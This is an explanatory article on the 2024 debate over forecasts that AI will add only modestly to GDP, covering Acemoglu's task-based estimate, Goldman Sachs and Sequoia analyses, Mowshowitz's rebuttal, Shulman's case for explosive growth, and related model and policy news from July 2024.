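# The July 2024 dispute over economists' modest forecasts for AI ("Denying the Future")

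## The forecasts of modest gains, up to June 2024

*AI #72: Denying the Future* is the July 2024 issue of writer Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter on artificial intelligence. In it, he accused economists and bank analysts of ignoring both what AI could already do and what it would later be able to do.

Most of the disputed forecasts concern gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a period. Whether a forecast refers to the level of GDP or its growth rate matters a good deal. If AI raises the level of GDP by 1 per cent over ten years, the economy ends the decade 1 per cent larger than it would have been without AI, which is about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. If AI adds 1 percentage point to the yearly growth rate, the economy ends the decade more than 10 per cent larger.

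Two measures of productivity also come up often. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to labour and capital combined. A firm that buys faster computers for its staff will probably raise its labour productivity, but its TFP rises only if output grows by more than the extra equipment can account for. A useful technology tends to add more to GDP than to TFP because it attracts investment, and the new capital also adds to output. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI are mostly chips, data centres and power supply.

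In this dispute, a modest-growth forecast is one in which AI adds at most a few per cent to the level of GDP over about ten years. Many of the critics expect transformative AI, which would change the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some expect explosive growth, in which the economy grows many times faster than it does today and doubles at least every few years.

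### Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, circulated the best-known forecast of modest growth as a working paper in the spring of 2024. The paper's final text and the journal version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), both forecast that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu calls the effect "nontrivial but modest".

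The method uses Hulten's theorem, the result that a small efficiency gain in one part of the economy raises total productivity by that gain times the part's share of GDP. If trucking makes up 2 per cent of GDP and hauliers cut the cost of doing the same work by 10 per cent, total productivity rises by 0.2 per cent. Acemoglu applies the theorem to work tasks instead of industries, so he needs only the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI will affect within the decade and the average fall in the cost of those tasks. He calculates each by multiplying two published numbers.

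To estimate the share of tasks, Acemoglu began with *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They took more than 19,000 task descriptions from a US database of occupations. Human annotators and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled each task by whether a large language model (a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text), or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it. Tasks that met this test were counted as exposed, meaning that AI could perform them or speed them up, whether or not doing so is profitable. Acemoglu took from this work a figure of about 20 per cent for exposed tasks, weighted by their value. The study also found that 19 per cent of workers have at least half of their tasks exposed, a separate figure that is easy to confuse with this one.

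Exposure measures technical feasibility, and Eloundou and colleagues expressly made no prediction about when anyone would adopt the technology. A firm may find it cheaper to leave an exposed task to a person. Acemoglu therefore took 23 per cent as the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years. The figure came from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Multiplying it by the 20 per cent of tasks that were exposed gave 4.6 per cent of all tasks.

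The cost saving comes from experiments with people at work. Noy and Zhang had found a gain of about 40 per cent when professionals used ChatGPT for typical tasks of their trade, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found 14 per cent in the first month after a customer-service firm gave its agents an AI assistant. The mean is 27 per cent. That is a saving on labour, though, and labour is only part of what a task costs. With a labour share of 53.5 per cent, the saving on the whole task shrinks to 14.4 per cent. The full sum is then:

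0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

That is 0.66 per cent over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 of a percentage point a year. In April 2024 the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in a post with the same title as the paper, quoted an abstract that gave a slightly higher figure, 0.71 per cent. The same calculation produces that figure with a labour share of 57 per cent.

Acemoglu thought even 0.66 per cent might be too high. The experiments covered work that is easy for a machine to learn because an answer is plainly right or wrong. In harder work, the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Allowing for such tasks lowered his upper estimate to 0.53 per cent. For GDP, which also benefits from the added investment, he estimated a gain of 0.93 to 1.16 per cent over ten years, or at most about 1.56 per cent with a large investment boom.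 The US economy produced a little under $30 trillion in 2024, so a 1 per cent gain is close to $300 billion a year, but spread over ten years it adds only about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth.

The forecast is a product of four numbers, so it changes in proportion to each of them, and some of the four had serious alternative estimates. Eloundou and colleagues themselves estimated that a language model alone could significantly speed up about 15 per cent of US work tasks, and that software built on such models would raise the share to between 47 and 56 per cent. Replacing 20 per cent with 56 per cent raises the result to about 1.9 per cent, which is nearly three times the original but still a modest-growth forecast. To reach a forecast that isn't modest, a critic has to change several inputs together or reject the method.

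Acemoglu's estimate leaves out some of the main ways in which past technologies made people richer. It doesn't count new tasks or products. (Acemoglu does discuss new tasks, but partly to warn that some, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, may do harm.) It also excludes faster scientific progress and improvements to machines and software in tasks that firms automated long ago. Anyone who expects these effects to matter much before 2034 will find the estimate too low. Adjusting its four inputs would not fix this, because none of them covers the missing effects.

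In an interview for a Goldman Sachs report of 25 June 2024, *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?*, Acemoglu said the disagreement was more about timing than about the technology's ultimate promise. He thought generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, could fundamentally change scientific discovery, but he expected few if any truly transformative changes within ten years. Many jobs in transport, manufacturing and mining require dealing with the physical world, and he did not expect AI to improve that work much soon. He therefore expected most of the near-term effect to fall on purely mental tasks.

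The interviewer, Allison Nathan, asked whether AI would get better and cheaper, as technologies usually do. "Absolutely," Acemoglu answered, but he doubted that more data and more chips would achieve this quickly. He said that twice as much text from Reddit might help a model predict the next word of a casual conversation without helping a customer-service agent fix someone's video service. He was also wary of claims that doubling computing power would double capability, because he saw no clear way to measure whether, for example, one summary was twice as good as another. He thought superintelligence unlikely even within thirty years. The forecast depends heavily on these engineering judgements, since it applies experimental results from early systems almost unchanged to the next decade.

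### Goldman's own, larger estimate

The bank's own economic forecast in the Goldman report was far above Acemoglu's, despite the report's reputation for scepticism, which its title encourages. Joseph Briggs, a senior global economist at Goldman, expected generative AI to automate 25 per cent of all work tasks once firms had fully adopted it. Labour productivity would then be 15 per cent higher, and TFP 9.2 per cent higher. By 2034 GDP would be 6.1 per cent higher than without AI, compared with 0.9 per cent in Acemoglu's forecast.

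Briggs's figure for TFP is higher than his figure for GDP because the 9.2 per cent assumes full adoption, whereas the 6.1 per cent allows for how slowly he expected firms to take up the technology. The most quoted contrast, 9.2 per cent against 0.53, therefore exaggerates the disagreement, since it compares Briggs's figure for full adoption with Acemoglu's ten-year figure. On GDP, where both estimates are for ten years, the gap is about sevenfold, compared with seventeenfold on TFP.

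Because the two had used similar methods, Briggs could trace the difference in TFP to particular assumptions.

| Step from Acemoglu's estimate to Briggs's | Percentage points of TFP |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 0.5 |
| Higher baseline share of exposed tasks | +0.3 |
| Counting tasks that are not cost-effective to automate today | +4.3 |
| Larger cost savings, from a wider set of studies | +0.9 |
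| Extra output from workers who keep their jobs | +0.8 |
| Displaced workers moving to other work, and new tasks | +2.4 |
| Briggs's estimate | 9.2 |

The size of each step depends somewhat on the order of the steps, so Briggs averaged two orderings to reduce this effect. Even so, 4.3 points, about half of the whole gap, come from the 23 per cent that Acemoglu borrowed from the study of computer vision. The two economists largely agreed on what AI could technically do but disagreed on how much of it would be profitable.

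Briggs was "very sympathetic" to the argument that automating many exposed tasks was not yet worth the cost, and he allowed that it might not become so within ten years. But he argued that the costs of new technologies tend to fall fast, that an AI application costs little to run once built, and that the eventual savings would amount to several thousand dollars per worker per year. These points support a large effect at some point, but they are much weaker evidence that it will arrive by 2034, and Briggs conceded that the gains might come later than people commonly assumed.

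To support the 2.4 points for reallocation and new tasks, Briggs cited historical evidence from the economist David Autor and colleagues, who found that 60 per cent of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. By Briggs's reading of their estimates, new occupations created by technology account for more than 85 per cent of employment growth since then. Nathan had put the same finding to Acemoglu, who answered that such effects are "not a law of nature" and depend on which technologies people choose to build. Briggs's argument is stronger over the long run, since a forecast that assumes no contribution from new work departs from the whole historical record. But that record covers eighty years and gives only loose guidance about any one decade.

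Briggs's forecast was also cautious by the standards of the report's later critics. He set aside studies that assumed rapid progress in robotics or the arrival of superintelligence, calling such outcomes possible but premature. Goldman's estimates depended heavily on how powerful it assumed AI would be. In the baseline scenario, AI added 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a ten-year adoption period. The figure was 0.3 with much less powerful AI and 2.9 with much more powerful AI.

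### The same formula with other inputs

In June 2024, the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel tested Acemoglu's estimate more directly. *AI and Growth* used his formula, which leaves out new ideas and faster science, but with input values they chose from the literature.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 0.20 | 0.185 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
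| Share of those profitable to automate | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Labour cost saving | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain, percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

Their central estimate is nearly 7 per cent over the decade, about ten times Acemoglu's. The MIT Stone Center, a research centre on inequality and work, compares the inputs and breaks the tenfold gap into factors of 3.0 for exposure, 2.2 for profitability, 1.5 for cost savings and 1.07 for the labour share. No single change accounts for the whole gap. Raising exposure alone to 60 per cent would give about 2 per cent over ten years, and raising profitability alone to 50 per cent would give about 1.4 per cent.

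The change to profitability is the best supported. Aghion and Bunel pointed out that Svanberg and colleagues had calculated their 23 per cent at current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. In the original study's scenarios, the profitable share would reach roughly 50 per cent in a decade if costs fell by about a fifth each year, which is close to one estimate of the recent decline in computing costs (22 per cent). If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 per cent. Aghion and Bunel added that computer vision was a doubtful stand-in for generative AI, which had lately been improving faster. This objection concerns the same number that accounts for half of Briggs's gap, and it is hard to see a good answer to it within Acemoglu's own framework.

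Aghion and Bunel's figure for exposure has weaker support. It comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that looked at the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks they contain. That study gives no share of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel assumed that the GDP share would be similar. Another study in their survey did look at individual tasks, and it put exposure in advanced countries at 18.5 per cent, slightly below Acemoglu's figure.

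The dispute over cost savings is about which experiments to count. Acemoglu had excluded a study by Peng and colleagues in which programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, gained 56 per cent. He argued that the task was unusually simple and that Copilot had been trained extensively on it. Aghion and Bunel included the study. They also used the gain of about 25 per cent that the customer-service agents reached after a few months, instead of the 14 per cent from their first month. Their estimate of cost savings came to 40 per cent. The later figure for the agents is surely more sensible for a ten-year forecast, but Acemoglu's worry about simple tasks remains fair, and three experiments are a weak basis for a claim about the whole economy.

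Aghion and Bunel also made estimates without the formula, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. The history of electricity also shows why such gains come late. Early factories arranged their machines along a single rotating shaft, as water mills had done, and kept that layout after they bought dynamos. Owners could rearrange the floor and build assembly lines only once each machine had its own small motor, from the 1910s. The delay was about thirty years. Aghion and Bunel counted from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, so they expected AI's gains within a few years of 2024. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the gains around 2050, so the comparison is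 more useful for estimating their size than their date.

They expected these gains to last only until the whole economy had adopted AI. Automating the production of ideas could raise the growth rate permanently, but they did not try to estimate by how much. A few large firms' control of data and computing power might slow growth by keeping new competitors out.

### Whether investors would be repaid

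The Goldman report also considered, in an interview with Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, whether AI could raise productivity and still lose money for the people who paid for it. Technology companies, utilities and others were about to spend an estimated $1 trillion on AI capital expenditure over the coming years, and Covello asked, "What $1tn problem will AI solve?" Goldman Sachs judged that the spending had produced little so far.

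Covello's argument began with cost. He said the internet had been a low-cost alternative from the start. Amazon could undersell Barnes & Noble because it did not have to maintain shops. AI, in his view, was an expensive way to replace low-wage work. His colleagues had found that it could update the historical data in their company models faster than a person could, but at six times the cost. He also did not accept that prices were bound to fall. Chips had become cheaper in the past because rivals kept pressure on Intel, but Nvidia, which makes the processors AI depends on, had no real competitor.

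Kash Rangan, who covered software companies for the bank, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. A Sun Microsystems server cost $64,000 in 1997, and within three years cheaper chips and free software could together match it for a fiftieth of the price. Eric Sheridan, his counterpart for internet companies, added that capital spending as a share of revenue was not much different from that in earlier investment cycles. Rangan and Sheridan conceded that AI still had no "killer application", and Sheridan said he could become more worried if widely used consumer products failed to appear in the next 6 to 18 months. Covello similarly said that investors' enthusiasm might fade if important uses did not emerge in 12 to 18 months. In the meantime he advised clients to stay invested in chip makers and utilities, since bubbles can take a long time to burst.

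Covello doubted the technology as well as the returns. He said that even basic summaries often came out "illegible and nonsensical", a claim about AI in June 2024 that any regular user could check and that Mowshowitz would later seize on. Covello also argued that if AI makes one company more efficient, its competitors can buy the same tool, and competition passes the savings on. Because those savings go to customers, his argument is a reason to expect thin returns for shareholders but not a small effect on productivity.

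David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital distinguished the two matters more carefully. In *AI's $600B Question*, also from June 2024, he estimated how much revenue the AI industry would need to justify its spending on chips. He started with Nvidia's revenue run rate, which is its current sales expressed as a yearly figure. He doubled this because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre, and energy, buildings and backup generators make up most of the rest. He doubled it again to leave a 50 per cent gross margin for the business that uses the computing power. The result was $600 billion, which implies a run rate of about $150 billion. The same method had given $200 billion nine months earlier.

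Cahn compared this with what he considered generous estimates of actual AI revenue, including $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and found a gap of $500 billion for each year of spending at that level. OpenAI had revenue of $3.4 billion, far more than any other AI start-up. The calculation is crude, but its assumptions are clear. Its main limitation is that Cahn treated revenue as a proxy for the value users receive, and users of a cheap product may get much more value from it than they pay.

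Cahn expected AI computing to become cheap because chip rental was turning into a commodity sold by the hour, new suppliers kept entering, and each generation of chips would cut the value of the one before. Investors had lost a great deal of money even on railways, whose owners had some power over prices because only so many tracks can run between two cities. Cahn thought the losses would again fall mainly on investors, while founders of new companies would benefit from the lower prices. "A huge amount of economic value is going to be created by AI," he wrote. But he called it a delusion to believe that artificial general intelligence was coming tomorrow and that everyone should therefore stockpile chips.

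## The reply of July 2024 and how well it holds

Mowshowitz published his newsletter on 11 July 2024, about two weeks after the Goldman report. He is an American writer with a degree in mathematics who has played the card game Magic: The Gathering at world-championship level, worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital and run a medical research company. He isn't an economist, and he offered no GDP forecast. In a section headed "The AI Denialist Economists", he argued that the forecasters had misjudged the technology so badly that their economics hardly mattered.

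Besides Goldman and Sequoia, Mowshowitz had in mind the economists who thought GDP growth "might expand 1.6% over ten years". The number looks like Acemoglu's highest estimate for GDP, which is a rise in the level of GDP over the decade, not in its growth rate. Allison Nathan made the same slip in her introduction to the Goldman Sachs report.

### What the models could already do

Covello had told Goldman Sachs that AI was nowhere near good enough even for basic summaries. Mowshowitz replied that he used Anthropic's model Claude several times a week to explain and analyse research papers. One satisfied user can't establish how often summaries fail, but Covello's claim was so sweeping that ordinary experience counts heavily against it. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (June 2026), Covello praised the technology's "incredible progress" but doubted its economics as much as ever.

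Errors that the user fails to notice are a more serious problem. Elsewhere in the newsletter, Mowshowitz quoted someone who found a language model wrong in subtle but critical ways on subjects he knew well, and seemingly brilliant on everything else. Mowshowitz took the worry seriously but thought being only subtly wrong was a huge improvement on what most people know about most things. That is a good answer for a curious reader but a weaker one for a bank, whose staff have to check the figures before a client sees them and so lose part of the time they saved.

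He also responded to the technology writer Edward Zitron (2024), who had reported in *Pop Culture* that the AI ordering system at some Wendy's restaurants needed human help with 14 per cent of orders, and that people still had to cook the food. Mowshowitz answered that the system therefore managed 86 per cent alone, that it would only get better, and that doing parts of many jobs was worth far more than the forecasters allowed. He added that Wendy's was using it because it was already better than the alternative. That doesn't follow, since companies often try things that fail. As Zitron noted, McDonald's had just dropped an ordering system installed in more than 100 restaurants, although that one did not use generative AI.

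Handling 86 per cent of the orders also doesn't necessarily save 86 per cent of the labour. In principle one person could handle the difficult orders from about seven drive-through lanes, but a restaurant with a single lane still needs somebody on hand unless the chain moves that work to a central office. Firms have to reorganise to get the saving, as factory owners did with electric motors.

Mowshowitz gave two examples of tests that made AI look worse than it was. One was a study of ChatGPT's programming, in which the success rate on hard problems fell from 40 per cent to 0.66 per cent (unrelated to Acemoglu's figure) when the problems dated from after 2021. The model had probably seen the older problems in its training data. Mowshowitz pointed out that the researchers had tested GPT-3.5, which was well out of date by July 2024. He was right that their result couldn't measure the skill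 of newer models, but he cited no repeat of the test on a newer one, and any model can score higher on problems it has already seen. He relied on programmers' accounts, including one from a programmer who put AI-written code into a commercial product every day and still thought AI was overhyped.

His other example, Project Naptime, is better supported by data. Project Zero, a security team at Google, tested how well language models could find flaws in software. Earlier testers had simply asked models to solve the tasks in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, and the models had mostly failed. Google's researchers let the models reason at length and gave them a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python programs. They also allowed up to 20 attempts and checked automatically whether each one had worked. By Mowshowitz's account, the score rose from 5 to 100 per cent for buffer overflows,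 in which an attacker makes a program write past the end of its allotted memory, and from 24 to 76 per cent for a harder group of memory attacks.

This is strong evidence that a bare question-and-answer test can miss most of what a model can do. The implications for the economy are less clear. Twenty attempts help a great deal when a computer can tell which one succeeded, but much less when a manager has to read twenty draft strategies and pick the best. Acemoglu had made almost the same distinction between tasks with a clear right answer and tasks without one. The two kinds of study also have different purposes. A test meant to show that a model can't do something dangerous should give it every advantage, as Mowshowitz argued, whereas a productivity forecast depends on what ordinary firms will get out of the model.

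### If no better model had ever come

Mowshowitz made one claim that readers can test with Acemoglu's own numbers. Even if Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that June, were the best model anyone ever built, he thought it would be more than good enough to beat the forecasts. Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent assumes that firms adopt AI in 23 per cent of exposed tasks. If they adopted it in all of them, with the same savings, the sum would be:

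0.20 × 0.144 ≈ 0.029

Total factor productivity would then rise by 2.9 per cent, more than four times the forecast, without any improvement in the technology. So the claim depends on whether adoption goes well beyond 23 per cent within ten years, and Mowshowitz said very little about that. He could have used Aghion and Bunel's point about falling costs, since a model that never improves can still become cheaper to run.

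But even 2.9 per cent is a modest-growth forecast. A larger gain with a frozen model requires a change in some other input. The labour saving could be higher than Acemoglu's 27 per cent, since the experiments behind that figure used models older than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Doubling it to 54 per cent, with full adoption, would give a gain of 5.8 per cent. Exposure could also be higher. At the top of Eloundou and colleagues' range, with Acemoglu's original savings and full adoption, the gain would be about 8 per cent. Both gains are substantial, but they depend on firms using AI everywhere it could help by 2034. Mowshowitz was probably right that the existing models could produce a gain above 0.66 per cent, but he had not shown that they could make that forecast look absurd.

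### Better models and share prices

Mowshowitz expected progress to continue, and he accused his opponents of doubting that models would get much better. Some of them did, including Zitron, who found it hard, if not impossible, to see how generative AI would go any further than it already had. Zitron cited research in which each equal gain in performance required exponentially more data, and a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that training a single model might cost $10 billion or even $100 billion within three years. Acemoglu accepted that models would improve but doubted that they would do so quickly.

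Small improvements may also matter more than they seem to. In another part of the newsletter, Mowshowitz quoted the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who noted that errors compound when a system works through a long series of steps. A system with a 2 per cent chance of failure at each step completes 50 steps without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time, but cutting that chance to half a per cent raises the success rate to 78 per cent. If firms hand over whole jobs only once a machine can finish them reliably, a modest gain in accuracy could cause a large jump in adoption, which Acemoglu's 23 per cent figure does not allow for.

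Mowshowitz also thought that share prices did not come close to reflecting what AI would do, but he gave no valuation. One strategist in the Goldman Sachs report, Christian Mueller-Glissmann, had found that only the most favourable AI scenario would give investors in large American companies above-average long-term returns, which suggests that prices already reflected considerable optimism. Mowshowitz sensibly conceded that Nvidia, Google or Microsoft might fall over the following year, and that it was hard to predict who would make money, but this makes share prices weak evidence in an argument about GDP.

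A sharper question came from one of the people he quoted, who reasoned that if utilities were going to spend nearly 40 per cent more to supply data centres, Microsoft and the others surely meant to pay them for it, and asked why they would if AI was worth so little. Covello's answer in the Goldman Sachs interview was that hype and the fear of missing out left large technology companies no choice but to join the race. On his view, heavy spending is evidence of what executives fear their rivals will do, and would be much the same whether or not the technology paid off.

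### Mistakes about the opponents

Mowshowitz was careless about the people he attacked. He attributed the Goldman report to Covello, who was one of several people interviewed for it. He also asked how a firm full of smart people could make such a mistake, without mentioning that the firm's own economist, Briggs, was far more optimistic than Acemoglu.

He also wrote that Acemoglu had decided to be "even more pessimistic". He probably took this from Zitron, who had written that Acemoglu had become more pessimistic within a month. But the May paper already contained the lower figure of 0.53 per cent and the view that AI was unlikely to bring large scientific advances within ten years, and Acemoglu was repeating himself in the interview. Zitron was unreliable on the rest of the report too. He wrote that Goldman had suddenly turned on AI, and he attributed to Briggs the idea that recent progress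 foreshadowed superintelligence. Briggs had been describing other people's studies, whose scenarios he thought premature.

Acemoglu's paper bases its calculation on four stated inputs, none of them zero, so the jibe that it shows only that "if you assume AI never does anything then it won't do anything" is a caricature.

Mowshowitz thought the analysts all lacked "situational awareness". In his view, they were intelligent people who applied habits learned from earlier technologies to AI without noticing that those habits did not fit. This might well describe Covello, who reasoned from Amazon and Intel. But it can explain a mistake only after somebody has shown that there is one, and showing that Acemoglu made one requires going through his assumptions.

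### The channels Acemoglu set aside

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics, observed that Acemoglu's paper begins with four ways AI could raise productivity: it can take over tasks from people, help people with the tasks they keep, improve tasks that machines already do, and create new tasks. The headline estimate covers only the first two. Tabarrok mostly accepted the arithmetic for those, but he objected that Acemoglu had dismissed the other two almost without argument and still claimed to describe AI's effect on the whole economy.

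The most interesting omission is AI's improvement of work that machines already do. Acemoglu gave it a single sentence because, he argued, generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software had automated. Tabarrok replied that the transformer, the design behind language models, was already helping to train robots, drive cars and detect credit card fraud. He also argued that most of the growth in the second industrial revolution came from using electricity, machine tools and cheap steel to improve production that was already mechanical. If AI cut costs by only 5 per cent in automated work that made up 20 per cent of GDP, Hulten's theorem would give a productivity gain of 1 per cent, which is more than Acemoglu's total estimate.

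Tabarrok thought Acemoglu treated new tasks unevenly, leaving the good ones out of his calculations but including estimates for bad ones, such as manipulative advertising. Using research on the harms of social media, Acemoglu estimated that the bad tasks might raise GDP by 2 per cent while lowering welfare by 0.72 per cent. Tabarrok saw no reason to assume that AI's new products would resemble social media, or that the harmful ones would outweigh the rest. These estimates are not part of Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent forecast, but they do shape the paper's tone.

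Tabarrok also doubted that a list of tasks exposed to AI could stay accurate for ten years. Few people drawing up such a list in 2018 would have included graphic design or creative writing, but a few years later both were near the top. He thought that even a moderate shift in science towards research that relies on computing could double the rate of productivity growth.

His critique is better than Mowshowitz's because he identifies which assumptions produce the low estimate. But he gives no estimate of his own, and the parallel with electricity supports a late effect as much as a large one. Acemoglu could accept much of this without changing his forecast for 2034. In the Goldman Sachs interview, he was open to AI tools revolutionising science over 20 to 30 years, provided people stayed in charge of the work.

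### Shulman's case for explosive growth

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas have influenced many people at the leading AI companies, made a far bolder argument on 27 June 2024 in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He argued that if AI and robots could do everything human workers do, the number of people would no longer limit growth. Machines would build more machines, and the economy could grow as fast as the whole system could copy itself, perhaps doubling every few months.

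The host, Rob Wiblin, asked why growth had been flat or falling for fifty years if this was where computers were heading. Shulman answered that if a country's population doubles, its output at least doubles once investment has caught up, because the new people can do every kind of work. But when the world's computing power doubled, the computer industry's revenue historically rose by only about a fifth of a doubling, because computers could do just a few of the economy's tasks. The first was arithmetic, which had once been a job for human clerks. The world now does billions of times as many sums as those clerks did, but it is not billions of times richer, because the activities that use those sums did not grow to match.

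There was also less computing than people imagine. Shulman estimated that one H100, an Nvidia chip that cost tens of thousands of dollars, could do roughly as much computation as a human brain. Making 10 million of them a year would add the equivalent of 10 million brains to a world of 8 billion, or about an eighth of 1 per cent. Earlier computers were closer to ant brains in computing power. This is a convincing reply to Wiblin, since nobody should expect so little computing to have changed the growth rate. It removes a piece of evidence against explosive growth but does not show that AI able to replace workers is on the way.

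Shulman estimated the room for growth from the energy in sunlight. Capturing 5 to 10 per cent of what reaches the Earth would provide about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so machines as efficient as brains could use that power to do the thinking of 50,000 people for every person alive. At $100 an hour around the clock, the work of each of those 50,000 would be worth nearly $1 million a year, for a total of almost $50 billion per living person.

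That last figure measures quantity and does not forecast income. Such a large supply of labour would push the price of labour down to a tiny fraction of today's wages. Shulman made the same point, saying that the price of a lawyer's time would collapse relative to the price of toast. He said people would spend their money on the things whose output had grown least, though he expected even that output to grow a great deal.

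### Bottlenecks and slow adoption

Economists who doubt this story usually object that tasks complement one another. A hospital that gets its diagnoses for nothing still needs nurses and beds, and the slowest part of the process sets the pace. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, that AI does a share *s* of them for free, and that the workers it replaces move to the rest. Output per worker then rises to

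1 / (1 − *s*)

times its old level. If AI does half of all tasks, output doubles and then stops rising, however clever the AI becomes. If it does Acemoglu's 4.6 per cent, the gain is 4.8 per cent at most, even with the tasks done for nothing. But at 90 per cent output is ten times higher, and at 99 per cent it is a hundred times higher.

The same formula supports the economists as long as people have to do a substantial part of the work, and supports Shulman if AI and robots can take over nearly all of it. His arithmetic story also illustrates bottlenecks. The two sides mainly disagree about whether any large group of tasks will stay out of reach. In his remarks about transport, manufacturing and mining, Acemoglu claims that some will, at least for a decade.

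Some of the bottlenecks were physical. Analysts at Goldman Sachs expected shortages of memory and advanced chip packaging to hold AI back for several years. Zitron reported from the same document that new power projects were waiting 40 to 70 months for a grid connection. Shulman thought people would overcome such limits when the rewards were large enough, and pointed to how quickly China and Dubai had built whole cities. His argument is plausible over twenty years, but less reassuring for near-term needs such as a substation required by 2028.

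Adoption was slow as well. Zitron cited a Goldman finding that only about 5 per cent of companies were using generative AI in regular production. Even Briggs, who was optimistic about AI, told Goldman Sachs' clients that adoption would probably stay too low for large productivity gains over the next few years. In his model, AI adds 1.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth if adoption takes 10 years, 0.7 if it takes 20 and 0.5 if it takes 30. Acemoglu expected small organisations to lag behind the technology companies, and warned that firms which automated too early might lose the people who knew how to fix things when they went wrong.

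Mowshowitz had no real answer to any of this, because he was arguing about what AI could do, not how quickly firms would change. Acemoglu's view that the forecasts differed mainly over timing fairly describes his disagreement with Briggs. It only partly describes his disagreement with Shulman, who thought it more likely than not that the great transformation would clearly begin within 20 years. A start in the 2040s would be compatible with Acemoglu's forecast for 2034, but not with his doubt, in the Goldman Sachs interview, that AI could work without human direction even in thirty years.

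Shulman offered a sign to watch for in the meantime. If AI is becoming a general substitute for workers, each doubling of computing power should bring in more revenue than the last, and the old ratio of a fifth should rise towards one.

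## The same week's model and policy news, and what followed

The attack on economists was one of more than twenty sections in the newsletter. Much of the rest covered the week's news about AI models and the companies and governments dealing with them. Some of that news bears on the dispute because it shows how good the models were and what governments planned to do about them.

### The models of July 2024

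Many users rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then three weeks old, the best model available, and Mowshowitz linked to another test that put it first. One developer he cited had mostly given up fine-tuning (training an existing model further on one's own data) because a better model always arrived before the work was finished. The academics Ethan Mollick and Matt Clancy similarly complained that new models made the results in research papers out of date by the time a journal printed them. Clancy suggested "living papers" that researchers would update with each new model.

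Google DeepMind also reported a training method, JEST, that cut training time by a factor of 13 and computing power by 90 per cent. It used a smaller model to select the batches of data most worth learning from. The gain came from choosing data well, whereas Acemoglu had doubted that more data would quickly make models better. Mowshowitz thought the method sounded impressive and wondered why Google would publish anything so valuable. The tests were on models that match images with captions, so they are weak evidence about chatbots.

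The week's mathematics news was the first progress prize of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for openly available models on the competition site Kaggle. The winning team solved 29 of 50 problems and received about $131,000. The runner-up solved 22. The top four teams all used DeepSeekMath-7B, a small Chinese model built for mathematics. Google's general-purpose Gemma 7B solved only 3 by default. Mowshowitz had not seen the questions and found the score hard to judge.

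Two years later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had scored 100 per cent on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, as AFP (July 2026) reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. NDTV (July 2026) reported in *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* that seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. The International Olympiad is much harder than the Kaggle contest. Its six problems require full written proofs, whereas the Kaggle problems required only whole-number answers.

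The comparison still overstates the progress somewhat, because the Kaggle teams had to run small models on modest hardware. A better baseline appeared two weeks after the newsletter, when Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 of 42 points. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. AI went from two-thirds of the marks to all of them in two years. This counts against Acemoglu's doubt that models would improve quickly, but it is little help in estimating how many tasks firms would find it profitable to automate.

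The main company news was that Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board and Apple, which was about to get one, decided not to take it. Observers can attend board meetings but can't vote. Mowshowitz presumed that both companies were worried about antitrust regulators.

### The Biden order and California's bill

Mowshowitz applied the word "denialist" to economists but not to policymakers. On policy, he complained that officials failed to mention AI's dangers and that the few existing safeguards would soon be lost.

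The safeguard he had most in mind was Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden had signed in October 2023. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it and instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The order's main safety provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry. Companies training very powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans, their safety test results and how they protected the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. The requirement started at 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used when Biden signed, or at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order did not require companies to get a licence to release a model.

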